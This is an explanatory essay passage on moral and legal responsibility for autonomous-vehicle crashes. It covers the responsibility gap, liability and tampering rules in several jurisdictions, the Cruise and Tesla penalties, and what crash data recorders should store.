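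The operator decided where the taxi worked and whether to keep it there. If its records showed 50 close passes on this street in a month and it kept sending cars, it deserves more blame than an engineer who never saw those records. The operator of a robotaxi fleet is often also the owner. A private owner could contribute by ignoring a safety update or installing a selfish ethics setting.

Remote staff usually have no part in a two-second manoeuvre, but they may have given the car wrong information beforehand. The agent who told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals made a mistake, but the company had designed the question and decided how the car would use the answer. Someone who deceived the sensors or altered the weights may have intended the harm. A maker that knew of the weakness they exploited and did not fix it would share the blame.

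Explicit ethical rules make part of the responsibility for a car's choices easier to trace. If the weight the car gives to a cyclist's risk is a number in a file, the company can find out who approved it and why. If a neural network learned from human drivers how much room to leave when passing, nobody chose that distance directly. The engineers chose the training data and the tests the network had to pass, so they answer for releasing it, but no single decision explains how closely the car passed a particular cyclist.

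### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes a definition in which the gap arises because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. The argument assumes that people are responsible only for what they can control. On that assumption, nobody is responsible for some of the harm a learning machine does, because its makers cannot fully control or predict it.

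*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) describes an opposing camp, which holds designers and manufacturers responsible for harm caused by their tools. Champagne and Tonkens add that supervisors and users should take responsibility for deploying such systems where the stakes are high. This camp can accept that nobody foresaw the particular crash, because a company that runs thousands of taxis knows that some will hit cyclists and chooses to take that risk. Similarly, the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for a bite even if they couldn't predict the victim.

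The reply works well for a planner with written weights, because people decided how much extra risk to a cyclist to accept for a shorter journey. It works less well for a learned planner, because nobody chose the particular distance the car kept from the cyclist.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses another kind of gap, which comes from group decisions. Suppose three managers vote separately on a car's sensors and its planner, and both must pass before release. One manager approves both, another approves only the sensors, and the third approves only the planner. Each component passes by two votes to one, so the car goes on sale, although two of the three managers think it isn't ready. Each of those two can say they voted against part of it.

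Braham and van Hees showed in 2018 that, in settings like this, a procedure can avoid both gaps in responsibility and its "fragmentation" only if one person decides everything. A company could require one named person to approve each release, though that person would still depend on other people's tests.

The law can decide who pays without settling who is to blame. *The Start Button Problem* notes that some philosophers call this "techno-legal solutionism", because a convention about payment avoids the moral question. The cyclist needs money for her treatment whoever is to blame. She may also want someone to explain why the car passed so close, and an insurer's payment does not explain that.

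Liability can also influence the ethics makers choose. If a car swerves away from three people and hits one, the injured person can argue that the car steered at them. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) warns that saving more lives may not make a decision easier to defend in court, which gives makers a reason to prefer the strategy with the lowest liability. The paper reports Wu's 2020 suggestion that the law might give makers immunity when a car carries out an approved ethical decision.

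Immunity would remove that incentive, but someone else would have to compensate the injured person. The approval would also have to cover the weights and software installed in the car. Otherwise, a maker could win approval for a principle such as "minimise harm" and then use risk estimates that favoured the car's passengers.

### Who pays and who can stop a service

*Mind the Gaps* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of claim that an injured person can usually bring. A negligence claim concerns whether someone took reasonable care. A product liability claim requires harm, a defective product and a causal link between them. Without a human driver, most of the liability falls on manufacturers and programmers. The table shows how the cyclist's case would differ from place to place.

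| Place | Who compensates the cyclist | Who can stop the cars | If an intruder altered the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The insurer, for officially listed cars | The transport secretary, once the new powers are in force | The insurer still pays if the car was driving itself |
| Germany | The vehicle's keeper, through compulsory insurance | The Federal Motor Transport Authority | The intruder may be liable in place of a keeper who was not at fault |
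| EU product law | The maker of a defective product | National approval authorities | The maker pays in full if a security defect contributed |
| California | Anyone negligent, or the maker of a defective product | The Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission | Ordinary liability rules apply |
| US federal law | Left mainly to state law | NHTSA can order recalls but does not license taxi services | A security weakness can lead to a recall |
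| China (Shenzhen) | The owner or manager of a driverless car | The authorities that approve its operation | The owner or manager probably still pays first |

In Britain, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the insurer to pay anyone hurt in an accident caused by an automated car that was driving itself. Injured people do not have to prove that anybody was careless, though they receive less if they were partly to blame. The insurer can then claim the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the maker.

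If the owner had installed software that the policy prohibits, the insurer would still pay the cyclist but could recover the money from the owner. It could also refuse to pay for the owner's injuries.

The Act has no separate rule for an outside intruder. It defines a car as driving itself when no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. A car with secretly reversed weights would still meet that definition, so the insurer would have to pay. If an intruder were steering the car remotely, it arguably would not meet the definition, and the cyclist might have to rely on other insurance rules.

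An attack on a whole fleet could also produce thousands of claims at once. *The Liability for Cybersecurity Breaches* cites 2017 evidence to Parliament from Matthew Channon and three colleagues, who suggested separate insurance policies or funds for mass hacking.

The 2018 Act covers only cars on an official list. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), writing for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, noted in June that the list was still empty.

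The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a system of permits and penalties, but most of it was still not in force in June 2026. Every authorised car will need an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal. A licensed operator will oversee journeys in which nobody on board is ready to take over. If a car can ask someone in the driving seat to take control, that person will not be criminally liable for how it drives itself. They lose this protection if they fail to take over in time, or if they deliberately interfere with the car to make it drive itself somewhere it isn't authorised to.

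The transport secretary will be able to suspend an authorisation if a car commits a traffic offence or no longer drives safely and legally, and can suspend it temporarily on suspicion alone during an inquiry. A company that gives false safety information, or withholds what it must provide, can face criminal charges, and so can the individual it named as responsible for that information. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 if the information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

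The rules on tampering are further along. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered the software in automated driving equipment, and the offence of fitting unsuitable parts has covered installing software. A workshop that sold an illegal selfish setting could therefore now risk prosecution.

A further offence, not yet in force, would cover some sensor deception in England and Wales. Someone who illegally created a danger on the road could be sentenced to up to 14 years in prison if the danger made an automated car break a traffic rule and kill or seriously injure a person.

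The transport secretary cannot authorise any car under the 2024 Act until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and both Houses of Parliament must vote on the statement first. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation, proposed ten principles and a minimum standard equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the consultation would stay open until September.

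The sixth draft principle, which comes closest to a rule about weights, is that cars should minimise risk to occupants and other road users without "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Whether the Munich ethical planner would comply depends on which planner it is compared with. In simulation, it caused more harm to people in other vehicles than the selfish planner but less than the standard one. The department left explainability out of the principles because it thought other rules could deal with that issue better.

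Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries even without fault. The limit is €10 million per accident if an autonomous driving function was in use, twice the usual amount. The keeper's compulsory insurance pays. The technical supervisor, who approves unusual manoeuvres remotely, can also be liable for a negligent decision.

If someone uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge or consent, that person is liable instead of the keeper, unless the keeper's own fault made the use possible. Parliament wrote this rule with car thieves in mind, and a court would have to decide whether an intruder who changes a weight is "using" the car. The maker must also report any manipulation it discovers to the authorities and take action.

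The European Union's new product liability rules, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), are due to apply from 9 December 2026. According to Inside Privacy, they make manufacturers liable regardless of fault and explicitly cover software and AI. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only about a third of member states had published draft laws to implement them as of June 2026.

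The directive covers products put on the market or into service after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. A taxi that entered service in November 2026 would generally stay under the old rules, even if it hit the cyclist in 2028. Germany's government has sent parliament its version, a bill to modernise product liability (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The law firm CMS gives the same planned starting date for the bill.

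A bad ethics setting could count as a defect under these rules. The directive lets courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A planner that put the lives of the car's occupants above other people's would break EU type-approval rules, so an injured pedestrian might not need any other proof of the defect. The cyclist's case is harder, because no EU rule sets how much weight a planner must give to a broken leg.

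Courts must also consider a product's cybersecurity when they decide whether it is defective, and a maker cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming an intruder who exploited the defect.

heise's *Update for liability law* notes that the German bill exempts open-source software that people develop and supply outside a business. The Munich researchers would probably not be strictly liable for their public code, but a taxi company that built it into a car would be liable for the car.

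**California and US federal law.** California applies ordinary negligence and product liability law, so the cyclist would have to prove carelessness or a defect. The state also controls services through permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend a company's cars, and reportedly barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. The Public Utilities Commission separately licenses passenger services. Since July 2026, police have also been able to send a manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

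The federal regulator, NHTSA, does not approve car models before sale, but it investigates defects and can order recalls, including for security weaknesses such as the one in the Jeep. A maker that complies with a federal safety standard can still face an injury claim in a state court.

Chinese cities wrote their own liability rules before national law did. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulation, the driver is liable if there is one. If there is no driver, the car's owner or manager pays, and can then recover the money from the maker or seller if the car was defective. Like the British scheme, this means an injured person does not have to sue a software company first. A 2023 national notice on pilot projects similarly made the company using the car pay first.

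### Penalties against Cruise and Tesla

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Pulling out of traffic is a sensible rule after many collisions, but the taxi's software had misclassified this one as a side impact and lost track of where she was.

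Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The later penalties all concerned what the company had told the authorities:

| Authority | Outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | Settlement over withheld information | $112,500 |
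| NHTSA, September 2024 | Consent order over incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department, November 2024 | Deferred prosecution after Cruise admitted filing a false report | $500,000 |

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits mattered far more, because the company could no longer run its driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

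The largest verdict concerns a car with a human driver. Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road at all times. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S at 62 mph through Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

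In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million between them in punitive damages, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Tesla blamed McGee entirely, while the plaintiffs argued that the company had misled drivers about what Autopilot could do. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

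Tesla has appealed the $243 million verdict over a fatal crash. The plaintiffs argue that the jury had enough evidence that there were defects and that the driver was misled (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. Business groups support the company because they think such awards could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*).

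The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court keeps the verdict, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation, so this limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

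Most such cases end without a public finding. In September 2026 Tesla settled a claim over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential. The judge had earlier allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead, partly because of the name "Autopilot".

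The Florida verdict against Tesla is only a partial guide to driverless taxis. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to a driver who had looked away from the road, but a taxi passenger has no duty to watch it, so more of the blame would probably fall on the companies. Neither that verdict nor the Cruise penalties settled whether a planner had divided risk fairly.

### What a crash record has to show

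To decide who is to blame for the cyclist's broken leg, an investigator must first find out why the car chose the narrow pass. The table reuses the invented risks from the first overtaking example. Its premise is that the car should count the cyclist's risk double, which would make it pass wide.

| Cause | Estimated risk to cyclist in narrow pass | Weight in use | Approved weight | Total, narrow pass | Total, wide pass | Choice |
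|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | Wide |
| Bad rule | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Narrow |
| Tampered setting | 2.0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Narrow |
| Wrong perception | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | Narrow |

In the last row, a sensing error makes the software underestimate the cyclist's risk by 60% in both passes. All three faults produce the same movement, so a record of only speed, steering and braking would not show which fault occurred.

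The weight in use distinguishes a perception error from the other two faults, a bad rule and a tampered one. Telling those two apart requires a comparison with the approved software version. The rejected trajectories show whether the software had evaluated a safer pass and why it scored that pass lower. Recorded sensor data can show whether the software misinterpreted a clear view of the cyclist or whether someone had placed a false object in the scene. A log of remote commands shows whether staff told the car to go ahead.

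A learned planner may have no weight to record. Investigators would need the exact version of the network and the data it received to rerun the scene and vary it. They could then find out, for example, whether the car would have left more room for a cyclist in brighter clothes.

Current rules require only some of these records. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of a driverless car to store data including its position, speed, software version and any commands sent from outside when events such as an accident, a near miss or an unplanned swerve occur. California requires automated cars to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the maker must keep it for three years. Neither rule mentions weights or rejected trajectories.

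The British Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes guidelines that the UN is preparing for recorders in automated cars. The recorder would note when the car started and stopped driving itself, when a person intervened, when the car made an emergency manoeuvre and when it detected a collision. After a serious event, it would probably also keep sensor data and the acceleration, braking and steering that the software requested. This data could help investigators find a perception error, but it would not show them that someone had changed a weight in the software.

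The draft guidelines set no storage period. Britain is considering 39 months, which would cover the three years in which an injured person can usually sue, plus three months to retrieve the data. China has required data recorders in new automated cars under a national standard since January 2026.

American federal rules rely more on reports. Under NHTSA's standing order, as amended in June 2025, companies must report serious crashes involving automated cars within five days. The form includes the software version, which a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Ordinary crash recorders mainly store a few seconds of speed, braking and airbag data. Because companies write these reports themselves, regulators need other evidence to discover an omission like Cruise's.

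Injured people also have difficulty getting evidence from carmakers. In the Florida case, Tesla said it did not have certain crash data, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. The new EU directive gives companies a stronger reason to cooperate. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker fails to do so, the court will presume that the product was defective.

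Britain plans to separate finding causes from punishing companies. Under the 2024 Act, specialist inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. A separate regulator will decide on penalties and will not have access to the inspectors' evidence. This may encourage engineers to speak more freely to the inspectors, but the regulator will need its own evidence that someone set a weight too low.

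The missing records would need little storage. A planner that compares 100 trajectories ten times a second produces 30,000 in half a minute. At one kilobyte each, their risks and costs would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the recordings from a car's cameras and lidar. Companies are more likely to object that the records reveal trade secrets, a concern the Department for Transport already reports about sharing data with insurers. Once the 2024 Act's powers are in force, the transport secretary will be able to demand such records from a company, but the company can only hand them over if the car saved them.
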